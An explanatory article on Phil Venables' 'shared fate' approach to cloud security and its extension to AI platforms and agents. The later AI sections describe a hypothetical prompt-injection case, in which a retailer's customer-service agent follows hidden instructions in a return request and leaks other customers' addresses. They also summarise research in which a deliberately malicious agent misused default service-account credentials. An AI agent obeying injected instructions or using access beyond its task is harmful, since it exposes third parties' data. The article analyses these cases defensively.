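# Phil Venables' shared fate model and responsibility for AI security in the cloud

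## How cloud providers and customers divide security work

Phil Venables was the first chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, which rents computing to other organisations. He came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where he had also been the first CISO, serving for 17 years, according to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus (2025). He joined Google Cloud in December 2020 and, according to ISC2's *Phil Venables*, remained its CISO until 2025. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Phil Venables* lists his present roles as strategic security adviser to Google, partner at the security investor Ballistic Ventures and senior adviser to Warburg Pincus.

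At Google Cloud, Venables promoted "shared fate", the view that a cloud provider should actively help its customers do their share of the security work, because the provider also suffers when attackers breach a customer. Shared fate is a response to the shared responsibility model, the standard division of cloud security, in which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own data, access and settings. Weaknesses in that model explain most of what Venables proposed. He and Google Cloud later extended shared fate to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and to AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model uses tools and takes actions as well as producing text.

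### What moves to the provider and what stays

A retailer that runs its online shop on servers in its own building does every security job itself, from locking the server room to deciding which employees may see customers' addresses. Microsoft says such a company owns "the whole stack".

Suppose the retailer moves the shop to rented virtual machines, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but exists in software, and one physical server can run many of them. The provider now guards the building, maintains the hardware and secures the software that runs the virtual machines. It also keeps each customer's machines isolated from other customers' machines, a duty set out in the US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024).

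Most of the security work stays with the retailer at this stage. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the customer installs updates and security patches for the operating system on each machine and maintains the applications it installs there. Amazon supplies a firewall, which filters network traffic, but the customer writes the rules for what gets through. If the retailer doesn't install the fix for a known security flaw in its shop software, Amazon has still done everything it promised.

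The retailer now replaces the orders database it installed on one of those machines with a managed database, a form of platform as a service (PaaS). Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility* describes how the work is divided for the company's Cloud SQL database. Google installs and maintains the operating system and database software, encrypts stored data by default, and applies the database maker's fixes during scheduled maintenance. The retailer still creates and administers its databases, is responsible for any of its own code that runs on them, and controls who can log in and what each login can do. It also has to configure the backup arrangements that keep the database running if a data centre fails. Customers can postpone maintenance and apply some security fixes ahead of schedule, so how long a vulnerability stays unpatched depends partly on the retailer.

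Finally, the retailer replaces its own mail server with a subscription to finished email software, which is software as a service (SaaS). The provider now secures everything up to and including the application, so the retailer has no servers to patch or code to check. It must still choose administrators. Google Workspace (2023) describes an office suite in which a "super administrator" can perform every task in the control console, so one careless appointment can expose the whole company's mail. Spammers can also put the retailer's address in the "From" line of their own messages, and Google Workspace makes the customer responsible for setting up the records that tell other mail systems how to treat these forgeries.

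At each step the provider has taken over another layer of software, but Google Cloud states in its documentation that customers always remain responsible for their data and their access policies. Microsoft's list of permanent customer duties adds accounts and endpoints, meaning the laptops and phones that people use to reach the service. Customers keep these duties for a practical reason, which is that only the retailer knows that warehouse staff need delivery addresses and should not see payment records.

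The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, warns executives that they cannot outsource the risk to their data, because their own organisation bears the financial, reputational and legal consequences of a breach. The agency does not sell cloud services, but it too advises customers to prefer types of service that leave them with the fewest duties, reasoning that the provider has more security resources and knowledge and more control over the service.

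### How a clear division fails in practice

A misconfiguration is an insecure setting that exposes a system without any flaw in the provider's software. If an employee of the retailer makes a storage folder public to share one file with a supplier, anyone on the internet can also read a customer list stored in that folder. The NSA points out that cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions automatically, without review by the provider's staff, and that providers have no duty to detect when an attacker exploits a customer's mistake. It also finds that customers often overestimate what the provider protects, and so leave necessary work undone.

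Reading the contract more carefully would solve only that last problem. Google Cloud lists the number of settings first among the model's difficulties. Each service has different options, and a customer has to understand the service in depth to know which ones are safe. The retailer's staff can apply little of what they learned from the virtual machines to the database. Even email products may differ from one another, since the NSA notes that finished software comes with a wide range of security models.

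Providers also launch new services and change existing ones all the time, so a configuration checked in January may have a different effect by June. The NSA adds that a provider's update can weaken a service's security, and that the processes meant to prevent this are not foolproof.

The diagrams that cloud companies publish divide duties one service at a time, but businesses run several services at once. Google Cloud gives the example of a company that moves an old application to virtual machines, uses Google's email and analyses its data in a third product. The retailer is in a similar position. One customer's address might be in the shop application, the order database and an email attachment, each with its own access rules, and strict rules in the database do not protect the attachment. If the retailer buys a competitor whose systems run on another provider's cloud, it inherits another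 set of rules.

Security duties are hardest to divide during incident response. Google Cloud concedes that each side's duties during an incident "aren't easily defined" and that many investigations need the provider's close help. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* attributes the difficulty to limited visibility, since the customer cannot see a tool's underlying security and the provider cannot see how securely the customer is using it. Both limits are partly deliberate. According to the NSA, customers usually cannot test the provider's infrastructure, while many providers promise to enter a customer's systems only in specific circumstances and often only with consent. These restrictions are sensible in normal operation, but during a break-in they prevent either party from reconstructing the whole event alone. The Australian guidance therefore has executives ask beforehand whether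 their provider is "willing and able to assist".

Cloud companies tend to suggest more certainty than there is about how much of the damage comes from misconfiguration. Google Cloud states in its documentation that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, and cites a list of top threats from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Misconfiguration is third on that list, but this ranking doesn't show that it causes most breaches.

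In newer figures, however, misconfiguration accounts for only a minority of cases. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) breaks down how attackers first got into customers' systems on Google Cloud in the second half of 2025. Misconfiguration accounted for 21% of cases, down from 29.4% in the first half of the year. Flaws in third-party software that customers ran themselves accounted for 44.5%, and weak or missing credentials for 27.2%. Google warns that these data cover only a subset of the activity it observed. The report also covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled across several companies' clouds. Attackers got in through misconfiguration in only 7% of those cases, while identity problems such as stolen logins and deceived help desks played a part in 83%. The two sets differ too much for either to represent cloud breaches in general.

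### Whose fault a breach is

The best-known figure in this debate is a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019) gave the forecast without data or a method for deciding fault, yet people often repeat it as though somebody had counted the failures. Gartner had made similar forecasts before. It predicted 95% through 2020, according to IT World Canada's *Why cloud security is everyone's business*, and at least 95% through 2022 (Gartner, 2018). Each time, Gartner gave executives much the same advice, which was to stop worrying about the provider's security and attend to their own.

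Google's figures for late 2025 roughly match Gartner's, though they come from a provider and cover only break-ins to customers' systems. Third-party software flaws, weak credentials and misconfiguration made up about 93% of the cases in Google's own cloud, and the shared responsibility model makes customers responsible for all three. In one episode, attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines within about 48 hours of the public disclosure of a flaw in a popular web framework. Patching that framework was the customer's duty, so a forecast that assigns fault by duty would blame the customer, but it is debatable whether a small retailer that failed to patch within two days was at fault in the ordinary sense.

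Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst who worked on security at Google Cloud, accepted the forecast's 99% figure in *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?*, a March 2021 post on Security Boulevard. He said that it "feels right" from experience, but argued that a figure like that is a sign of something wrong with the arrangement. He asked whether the companies that built the cloud or the companies that use it have more money, knowledge and people to deal with hard cloud security problems. A system that leaves nearly all the failures with the less capable party has probably assigned some of the work to the wrong one.

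Chuvakin also saw that the percentage is a poor target. Suppose customers cause 99 failures a year and the provider causes one, which gives Gartner's 99%. If everyone moves to a careless provider that causes 33 a year, the customers' share drops to 75%, but they are worse off. If they move to a superb provider that causes one failure in a hundred years, their share rises to 99.99%, though they still cause the same 99 failures a year themselves. The useful change would be for customers to reduce their own failures, but halving them while the provider still caused one a year would lower their share only to about 98%.

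Chuvakin concluded that the industry had to "transcend, not discard" the shared responsibility model. His argument is good, and the Australian agency's advice supports its premise about resources, but it does not show that help from a provider would reduce customers' failures. Customers also have to do some of the work themselves, whatever the provider's resources, since Google cannot know which of the retailer's staff should read which file. When Chuvakin wrote this, he worked for a company that was about to offer the remedy.

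In *Cloud Security Megatrends with Phil Venables* (2022), an episode of the Google Cloud Platform Podcast, Venables called the shared responsibility model "contractually correct" and said that the industry accepts its dividing line between provider and customer quite well. He objected to people treating the model as a "shield" that separates the provider from the question of whether it should be giving customers substantial help to run securely. He wanted providers to help with the customer's share of the work, for instance by shipping products with safer default settings. When customers struggle with a task on their own side, he wanted the provider to ask whether its products and guidance had made the task too hard.

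Google Cloud says in its documentation that it believes in shared fate "instead of shared responsibility", but further down it describes shared fate as building on shared responsibility. Only the second description fits what Venables said. He asked providers to do more for their customers, but his criticism does not transfer any of the customer's contractual duties, or the liability for failing in them, to the provider.

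## What shared fate asks of a cloud provider

### The reliability programme behind the phrase

Google applied the idea of shared fate to outages before applying it to security. In *Introducing Google Customer Reliability Engineering (CRE)*, Dave Rensin (2016) announced a programme to create "shared operational fate" between Google and its cloud customers. Rensin, who directed the programme, complained that cloud companies asked businesses to bet their livelihoods on a platform and gave them white papers in return. He proposed that Google's own engineers inspect customers' systems and help keep them running.

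Venables bases his case on what customers care about, which is whether their own application works. Its reliability is the product of the provider's reliability and the reliability of the customer's design, code and operations. Suppose Google's platform works 99.99% of the time and the retailer's shop software works 99% of the time. If the two fail independently, the shop is open 0.9999 × 0.99, or about 98.99%, of the time, with roughly 436 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A perfect platform would reduce that downtime by about four minutes, whereas raising the shop software's reliability to 99.9% would reduce it to about 48 minutes.

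Rensin took the remedy from site reliability engineering, Google's practice for running its own services. Specialist engineers agree to look after a team's system if it passes a strict inspection and the developers maintain the monitoring and join reviews after failures. The system must also stay within its "error budget", the downtime its reliability target permits (43 minutes a month for a 99.9% target). If the developers neglect their part, the specialists "hand back the pagers" and the developers answer their own alarms again.

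Google offered customers much the same terms. Luke Stone, also a director of the programme, said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *Customer Reliability Engineering with Luke Stone* that his team reviewed an application and coloured each risk red, orange or green according to its likely damage and frequency. Customers could "take it or leave it", but Google would help run the application only once they had dealt with the critical items.

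From then on, alarms on the customer's side also went off at Google. Rensin (2017) pointed out in *Reliability When Everything is a Platform* that a target of 99.99% permits 4.32 minutes of downtime a month, and nobody can notice a fault, gather data and file a support ticket in that time. The two sides therefore watched the same measurements, and the monitoring system opened tickets automatically. They also reviewed every failure together, and Rensin thought something was wrong if a review did not give each side something to fix. If a customer's mistake had caused the outage, Google had to ask how its platform could make that mistake harder to repeat.

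Google charged nothing extra for this. Rensin argued that paid work would undermine a partnership of equals, and that keeping the service free let Google withdraw from a customer that stopped doing its part. He expected the vast majority of customers to decline because of the effort involved.

### From outages to security

Venables and Sunil Potti, who ran Google Cloud's security business, adopted the phrase for security on 2 March 2021 in *Announcing the Risk Protection Program* (Venables and Potti, 2021). They used it to launch an insurance scheme and a tool for customers to measure their own risk. They did not mention Rensin's programme, so it is unclear how much they took from it beyond the words. His multiplication applies only loosely to security, because attackers, unlike hardware faults, target the weakest part of a system. The practical point still holds, since a public storage folder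 stays public however well Google guards the data centre.

Nine days later, Google announced a paid service that resembled Rensin's free one. In *Mission Critical Services*, Jester (2021) said engineers would assess a customer's most important systems, guide the repairs and open a live crisis call within five minutes of a problem. Customers had to buy this on top of Premium Support, and Google Cloud still lists it as an extra purchase. A provider is less free to stop helping a careless customer who is paying for the help.

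The connection with insurance also confused people. A host of the Google Cloud Platform Podcast told Venables that if his house burned down, the insurer's house would still be standing, so he could not see what fate they shared. Venables replied that he meant something broader than insurance, and that shared fate was "more of a philosophy" than a specific thing. Because it is hard to hold a company to a philosophy, the five practices that Venables published the same month, January 2022, are a better guide to what he wanted providers to do.

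### The five practices

Venables (2022), in *Megatrends drive cloud adoption—and improve security for all*, began with secure defaults, which are protective settings that are on from the start and stay on unless the customer weakens them. They prevent errors of omission, so the retailer's new storage folder is private even if nobody on the staff has read about access settings. Resilient Cyber's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* cites Amazon, which made storage private by default only after many customers had exposed data by accident. Defaults protect less when an employee opens the folder on purpose to share a file with a supplier, and Venables accepted that some customers would change the settings. Providers can make such changes harder, and according to ITPro, Amazon now makes it very difficult to open storage to the public.

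Defaults apply to one product at a time, but some of the retailer's problems come from the way its shop, database and analysis tools fit together. Venables proposed blueprints for these problems. A blueprint is ready-made configuration code that sets up a group of cloud services with recommended security settings. Google Cloud says its security teams write, test and regularly update many of its blueprints. A retailer that rewrites the code to suit an old application loses some of the assurance that this work provides.

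Venables also wanted a policy set at one level to configure everything beneath it, which prevents inconsistencies between layers. For example, Google Cloud recommends a company-wide policy that blocks firewall rules admitting traffic from the whole internet. The policy then also covers any test project a developer creates later. Decisions at the top matter more under this arrangement because a mistaken exemption there also applies to everything beneath it.

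The fourth practice is to offer advanced security features across all products, including new ones at launch. Otherwise the retailer might adopt a new analysis product and find it lacks a control the staff rely on everywhere else. Venables called this a balancing act, because building every control first delays the launch.

A provider can offer a security feature everywhere and still charge for it. Venables wrote that enhanced features "may be chargeable", but argued that they would still cost less than the same protection in a customer's own data centre. That comparison is more relevant to a bank with a large security budget than to a small retailer, which would often go without the protection rather than build its own. Resilient Cyber describes a major incident at Microsoft in which most users lacked adequate logs because they had not bought a more expensive subscription.

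Finally, the provider should supply evidence that its controls work, through certifications, audit material and clear records of how systems are configured. This evidence can correct a false belief, such as the retailer's assumption that a certain control is protecting its data, though it can't close an open folder. Customers usually cannot test the provider's infrastructure themselves, and the evidence partly makes up for that.

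The provider builds or supplies all five, which makes the security version different from Rensin's. His customers had to pass an inspection, fix the problems it found and attend reviews, and Google had to respond when their alarms went off. Venables' list does not place such requirements on either side. Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud told ITPro that a dedicated team works with customers on their move to the cloud, but helping with a move is a smaller commitment than joining every emergency. The looser arrangement has some merit, because a default protects customers who would never submit to an inspection, and if Google withdrew security protections from a careless retailer, the people whose addresses the retailer holds would suffer.

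Compulsory multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which users need a second proof of identity besides a password, is the closest Google Cloud comes to a binding duty. Users who do not enrol lose access to the tools. SecurityWeek reported that Google would require MFA from early 2025 for everyone who signs in with a password, and Google Cloud planned to include people who log in through another company's identity system by the end of 2025. Google Cloud later delayed the timetable, giving 12 May 2025 as the earliest enforcement date for personal accounts and 15 September 2026 for company accounts that use passwords.

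Tightening a setting on systems already in use is hard for any vendor, because an abrupt change can stop a working system. After spammers abused a customer setting in a product from the security company Proofpoint, the firm's Ryan Kalember said it could not overhaul customers' configurations without consulting them, so it nudged them "progressively more aggressively over time". Resilient Cyber notes that customers sometimes disable a default entirely because it is too strict, which may leave them less secure than a milder setting would.

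### Whether helping customers pays

Venables expected providers to do all this because it would be good for business. He described a flywheel in which strong, visible defaults raise customers' confidence, so they move more of their work to the cloud, and having more sensitive work there leads the provider to build stronger defaults.

Better defaults do not always raise confidence, partly because customers rarely notice a breach that didn't happen. Chuvakin said on the podcast that he had seen Google build products that were objectively very secure but that customers did not trust. Venables answered that customers trust a provider more when they keep some control, such as by managing their own encryption keys, and when independent auditors confirm what the provider tells them. The flywheel therefore depends on evidence that customers can check as well as on good defaults.

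Confidence influences where companies put their work. Rensin pointed to Dropbox, which left its public cloud provider in 2016 after expressing a desire to "control their own destiny". But price and features matter too, and a customer whose software depends on one provider's special products may have to stay after losing confidence. Venables conceded that work becomes less portable as customers use more of those products. As leaving becomes harder, the provider has less reason to worry about disappointing its customers.

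Cost makes it plausible that a cloud provider will offer better defaults as it takes on more work. Google puts security chips in its servers as standard, and Venables argued that at Google's scale each one costs less than a smaller organisation would pay for the same protection. But growth also means that a stricter default might break more existing systems, and a provider can spend the extra revenue on other things.

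Venables added that a loss of trust in one cloud damages trust in all of them. He meant this as a reason for every provider to care about security, but it also weakens each provider's incentive to do so. If a breach drives customers away from the whole industry, the careless provider bears only part of the damage. Competitors also benefit when a provider prevents a breach.

When a podcast host suggested that shared fate requires shared incentives, Venables said, "We could probably have a debate on that," and then restated the commercial case. The incentives overlap but are far from equal, because if a breach put the retailer out of business, Google would lose one account.

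If the flywheel works, it also concentrates more of the world's computing in a handful of companies. Venables advised customers to trust their cloud provider's basic controls, such as encryption, and to consider an independent product that checks whether their systems are configured as they think. Such a product could detect the retailer's public folder, but it would help little if the provider itself failed. Resilient Cyber quotes Kemba Walden, then the acting US national cyber director, on the "potentially catastrophic disruptions" that a cloud failure could cause.

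The US government was asking technology companies for much of what Venables wanted. Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber security agency CISA, called for products that are "secure by design", and the National Cyber Strategy of 2023 proposed shifting responsibility to the organisations best placed to reduce the risk. Storage that is private by default fits both programmes. But the government was addressing technology makers in general, and it argued that the most capable should carry more of the burden, while Venables' argument depends on providers finding the work profitable. The difference matters for features such as security logs, which a capable provider could include for everyone but can also sell.

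### Evidence from break-ins

If shared fate works, attackers should get into fewer systems through misconfiguration and weak credentials. Misconfiguration's share of break-ins on Google Cloud fell from 29.4% to 21% during 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributed 47.1% of incidents to weak or absent credentials in the first half of that year and 27.2% in the second half. In its 2026 report, Google judged that its secure defaults and stronger protection of credentials were "potentially" the reason attackers had changed their methods.

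Percentages cannot establish this, because one cause's share falls whenever another cause grows. Break-ins through flaws in third-party software rose from 2.9% of the total to 44.5%. Suppose there were 100 break-ins in the first half of the year, 3 of them through software flaws. If the second half had 78 through software flaws and the same 97 by other routes, credentials would account for about 27% of the new total and misconfiguration for about 17%, even though neither had caused fewer break-ins. The defaults may have helped, but the credentials share could have fallen just as far if they had no effect.

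The figures from before that surge are slightly more favourable to Google. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, when software flaws still played little part, Google recorded a 4.9% decrease in access through misconfiguration and a 5.3% decrease in compromises of interfaces. These are also changes in the mix of incidents, so a shift in attackers' preferences could explain them.

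Chuvakin is cautious about attributing the surge to AI. In an unofficial commentary, Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), he expected some readers to credit AI with finding more software flaws and replied that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct". One possible explanation is that serious flaws appeared in two popular software products and attackers exploited them heavily in late 2025.

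Even if Google is right about its defaults, attackers have moved to exploiting software that customers run and fail to patch, which defaults do little to protect. Google now advises customers to block attacks on a newly disclosed flaw within 24 hours and install the full fix within 72, but a small retailer would struggle to meet either deadline.

More direct evidence for secure defaults comes from consumer accounts. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reported in 2022 that the company had automatically turned on two-step verification, its name for MFA, for more than 150 million people and had seen 50% fewer compromised accounts. According to SC Magazine, this meant that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of MFA from any advantage the enrolled accounts already had. TechTarget asked Google for more information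 about the figure but received no reply. It also found users on Google's help forum asking how to turn the feature off.

A halving is still a large effect, and MFA makes a stolen password less useful. But it does not stop some attacks on company accounts. In some of Mandiant's cases, deceived help desks reset the MFA along with the password. A fair test of Google Cloud's MFA requirement would compare break-ins per company account before and after enforcement, using accounts not yet subject to the rule as a control group.

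## Applying shared fate to AI platforms, models and agents

In 2023 Venables extended shared fate to AI. He said Google's belief in shared fate led it to invest in "end-to-end governance tools, opinionated guidance, and best practices" for keeping customers' data and models safe. Opinionated guidance recommends a particular configuration rather than listing the options, as ordinary documentation would. Schadler and Popova-Jones, who both worked at Google Cloud, quoted the remark in their article for the company, *From turnkey to custom* (2023). The article sorts customers' use of AI into four cases, according to how much of the model the customer controls.

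### Four ways to use AI

Suppose the retailer builds its own model on Google's AI platform to predict which orders customers will return. The retailer chooses the data, trains the model and deploys it, so it controls most of the process and most of the risks. Google runs the platform. It also offers advice from its security staff, tools for explaining a model's decisions or monitoring it after launch, and controls that make it harder to copy data out of the platform.

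The retailer could instead customise a Google model with its own catalogue and past emails. Google would then develop and secure the underlying model and govern the data used to build it, while the retailer would be responsible for the data it adds and for testing the result. Google also provides safety filters, several tuning methods, and records of where data and models came from.

The retailer could also use an unmodified model in its own software, for instance to translate product reviews. Google then controls the model, while the retailer decides what to use it for. Schadler and Popova-Jones advise customers in this position to stay within the uses and limits that Google documents, test rigorously and keep monitoring after launch. Google offers filters and identity tools for this kind of use too.

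Finally, the retailer's staff might use a writing assistant inside ready-made office software. Google manages all of the model's development, and the retailer mainly controls whether to accept, edit or decline what the assistant produces.

The scheme resembles the older progression from rented machines to finished software. It suits AI that produces text for a person to read, but it suits agents less well. When an agent issues the refund itself, no person can reject a bad decision first. An agent can also have access to the retailer's most sensitive records while running on an unmodified model, so how much the customer controls the model is a poor guide to how much damage the system could do.

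### SAIF and the platform's protections

Google's general guidance on securing AI systems is the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), first published in 2023. Schadler and Popova-Jones recommended it to customers who build models and to those who integrate them. In 2026 Venables told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that SAIF had progressed from principles to "some decent level of detail", and that Google had then handed it to an open foundation to create the Coalition for Secure AI. A year earlier, in tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO*, he had described the coalition as a community approach to building standards. The transfer should let other companies shape the guidance, but a small retailer may have nobody with time to apply it, so protections already in the platform matter more to that customer.

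The current platform is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Google unveiled in April 2026 as the successor to Vertex AI, according to Blockport's *Google makes agent governance native in Gemini*. Google Cloud advertised it as a foundation where security and identity are "included by default", but its documentation only partly supports that claim.

Cuevas and Patankar (2026), in *Raising the security baseline*, announced that Google was automatically switching on the Standard tier of Security Command Center, its monitoring service, free for eligible customers. The service runs more than 44 checks for misconfigurations, detects unprotected use of Google's Gemini models and reports when a model or agent violates a guardrail. It mostly warns customers about problems and leaves the fixes to them. Advanced threat detection and fuller AI protection are part of the Premium tier.

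Other protections are strict once a customer has set them up. Agent Identity gives each agent its own identity, and by default an attacker who steals the agent's credentials can't use them elsewhere. The agent starts with access to little beyond its own logs, memory and models. However, the customer must select Agent Identity when deploying the agent, according to the April 2026 instructions in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Agent Gateway inspects traffic between agents and the tools they use. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* says that access policies block every connection nobody has explicitly allowed, but deploying the gateway is the last of six steps in the recommended setup. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* that both products became generally available in July 2026.

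Model Armor filters out harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* says customers can screen two million tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words) a month free and then pay $0.10 per million. If the retailer's agent held 10,000 conversations a month at 2,000 tokens each, the bill would be $1.80. Price is therefore no real obstacle, but somebody still has to configure the filter and decide how strict to make it, since one that is too strict would turn away honest customers. Google Cloud also lists Model Armor's findings in Security Command Center as a Premium and Enterprise feature, so a customer on the free tier may see less of what the filter catches.

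### A leak at the retailer

The retailer now puts a customer-service agent on its website, using an unmodified Google model. The agent looks up deliveries through a service account, an identity that software uses in place of a person's login. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* states that such an agent can access everything its service account can. A hurried developer has let this account read the whole orders database. An attacker submits a return request with hidden instructions to find other people's orders and put their addresses in the reply. The agent follows them, and the retailer learns of the leak weeks later from a customer.

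| Failure | Under shared responsibility | Under shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| The account can read every order | The retailer's, because it controls access | The retailer still sets the rule, but Google should start agents with narrow access and flag broad grants |
| The model obeys the attacker | Unclear, because Google controls the model and the retailer chose to expose it to strangers' messages | Google should make the model harder to fool and supply limits that hold when someone fools it |
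| No filter checks the request or the reply | The retailer's, because it did not configure one | Google should supply customer-facing agents with a filter already on |
| Nobody notices the leak | The retailer's, because it monitors its own systems | Google should raise an alarm about unusual access, and the retailer should act on it |

Shared responsibility and shared fate differ most over the filter. Under shared responsibility, Google can say that it offered Model Armor and the retailer ignored it, whereas under shared fate, Google would have to ask why an agent that talks to the public could go live without a filter. The two models differ least over the database, because Google cannot know that an agent answering a question about one delivery should have access only to that order. The retailer's contract stays the same under both models.

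The database rule is also the most valuable of these protections. A filter will miss some attacks, but if the database returns only the logged-in customer's orders, an attacker's hidden instructions can retrieve only the attacker's own order. Google Cloud publishes a similar worked example, a warranty-claims service in which Agent Gateway sends each claim through Model Armor before the agent reads it. Model Armor looks for injected instructions and masks personal information. The example works much like a blueprint, and a retailer that followed it would be far safer, but its staff would first have to find the example and build it.

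### When researchers disputed Google's defaults

Two cases from 2026 show how Google responds when one of its own settings is weak. The first involved API keys, strings of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer's project. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets and could appear in a web page's public code. Joe Leon of Truffle Security, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, reported that these keys could gain access to Gemini without warning if anyone on the same project turned on the Gemini API. A stranger could then use a key to read files the customer had stored in Gemini and run up charges. Leon searched a public archive of web pages and found 2,863 such keys, including some of Google's.

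Truffle Security reported the exposed keys to Google in November 2025, and Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", which made Google responsible for the fix. Google had first treated the exposed keys as customers' mistakes, although the customers had followed its instructions.

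Google then changed the defaults. It announced that from 19 June 2026 Gemini would no longer accept keys that weren't restricted to particular services. It also made new AI Studio keys work only with Gemini by default, and scheduled the older type of key for rejection in September 2026. The June change came almost seven months after the report, and customers carried the risk until then. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays a developer's account, posted on Reddit, of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. Truffle Security makes a tool that searches for leaked keys.

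In the other case, Google left more of the work to customers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the service account that Vertex AI gave to deployed agents by default. In *Double Agents*, the team described building a malicious agent and using the account's credentials to read all the data in the test project's storage, along with Google's restricted software. Because the researchers designed the agent to misbehave, the test shows how much damage a compromised agent could do but gives little evidence of how easily an attacker could compromise one. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) had already reported in *Double Agent* that default configurations in Vertex AI let users with few privileges take on more powerful roles.

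Google responded to Unit 42 by documenting more clearly how the platform uses accounts, and it advised customers to supply their own service account with only the permissions an agent needs. It also confirmed that the default account could not alter the software images used in production. But according to an August 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents that use service accounts still get the shared, Google-managed account unless the customer chooses another. Google may have reduced that account's permissions since the research, but shared fate would call for changing the default itself rather than telling customers how to replace it, which is a shared responsibility approach.

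Google has some reason to think customers would accept stricter defaults. Venables told tl;dr sec that when Google shipped company-wide policies with the protections already on, about 99.5% of customers kept them, even though some of the changes could break existing systems. Customers may have kept them out of inertia, but inertia also leads customers to leave an agent's excessive permissions in place.

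### Who should deal with prompt injection

Google at least offers a filter. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a 2026 article by someone at a company that looks for flaws in AI tools, describes six to eight months of reporting such flaws to AI vendors. The vendors "almost universally" answered that they were responsible only for the model, and that prompt injection and user error were out of scope. The article does not name the vendors, so readers can't check how common that answer is.

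The vendors' position has some merit, since no vendor can promise that a model will never follow a hidden instruction, and the customer decides what the model can reach. But customers cannot retrain the vendor's model or redesign its browser, and an attack often depends on weaknesses on both sides. The article proposes dividing duties by layer. A company that builds its own agent would be responsible for the system's design and data flows, and the vendor for the model's integrity and the platform's safeguards. In the retailer's case, the retailer and the vendor could still disagree about whether the missing filter was a platform safeguard or part of the system's design.

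*Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), a proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, is more specific about filtering. Under the proposal, customers who train and host a model do all the filtering, and those who call a provider's model share the work with the provider. Manral assigns customers much of the filtering even in finished software, while acknowledging that such software hides the model from them. This is hard to defend because it gives the work to the party that can see the least of the model. In Schadler and Popova-Jones's account, Google manages the development of finished applications from end to end.

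In 2025 the professional association ISACA divided responsibility among three parties, comparing the model's maker to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to a driver. The maker secures the model, the platform filters content and keeps logs, and the customer controls the inputs and checks the outputs. This describes the retailer better than a two-party division, because the retailer is Google's customer and also runs a service for shoppers. But the analogy does not fit the leak, where the driver is the attacker and the people harmed are not in the car. ISACA comes close to shared fate in expecting platforms to give customers continuing support and settings that help them use AI responsibly.

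### Venables on agents in 2026

Venables now thinks that discussions of AI security focus too much on individual attacks. He expects thousands of attack techniques to appear over the years, and told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that organisations should concentrate on five areas of control that limit all of them: the software lifecycle, data governance, operational risk, identity and access, and testing and validation. Testing has to be continuous because an AI system's behaviour can drift even when nobody has changed the system. At the retailer, tighter access controls would have limited the leak whether the attacker used a return request or a technique not yet known.

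Operational risk includes what Venables calls deterministic controls, which are fixed rules outside the model that give the same answer every time. In Curiouser & Curiouser's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI, Agents, and What Comes Next*, he said "you should not just rely on the agent behaving" and compared these controls to the circuit breakers that banks put around trading algorithms. A retailer might let its agent discuss any refund but have the payment system reject refunds above £100 that a manager hasn't approved.

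He also wants security to "shift down", so that agents inherit controls from the platform they run on instead of developers adding them to each one. This would cover agents a company buys as well as those it writes. He admits that much remains unsettled. An agent might borrow a person's permissions, have its own, or receive a temporary identity for a single task, and each arrangement needs different controls. That uncertainty makes it harder for a provider to choose one secure default for every agent.

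Venables does not mention shared fate in either 2026 interview, so connecting it with these views is an interpretation. The best support comes from the 2025 conversation, where the interviewer cited Google's shared fate model when asking how the industry could build more security into platforms, and Venables agreed and answered with secure defaults. The ideas are still distinct, because shared fate concerns what a provider owes its customers, whereas a large bank could shift controls down into its own platform without Google's help.

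Venables now works at Ballistic Ventures, which gives him an investor's interest in the subject. In an interview on Curiouser & Curiouser, he argued that AI agents let small teams afford protection they previously could not. He illustrated this with companies in Ballistic's portfolio, including Armadin, which sells simulated attacks, and BreachRx, which helps manage incidents, so Ballistic gains if listeners agree. He also said that strong multi-factor authentication, divided networks and minimal access rights still defend against attackers who use AI, advice that favours no particular start-up.

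## Who pays when something goes wrong

Secure defaults and filters can make a leak less likely, but if the retailer's agent still gives away customers' addresses, the retailer has to pay for investigators, lawyers and perhaps compensation. Google has used the phrase "shared fate" for two financial arrangements: insurance that customers buy from outside insurers, and a promise to cover certain copyright claims against customers.

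### The Risk Protection Program

In March 2021, Venables and Potti launched the Risk Protection Program, which helps Google Cloud customers get insurance. A Google tool called Risk Manager checks how a customer has set up its systems on Google Cloud and produces a report on their security. The customer works with a broker to send the report to two insurers, Allianz and Munich Re, which use it to decide whether the customer qualifies for a policy called Cloud Protection + and what to charge. Jody Yee of Allianz said the insurers were "tying premium pricing to actual security posture", so a customer that corrected its settings might pay less.

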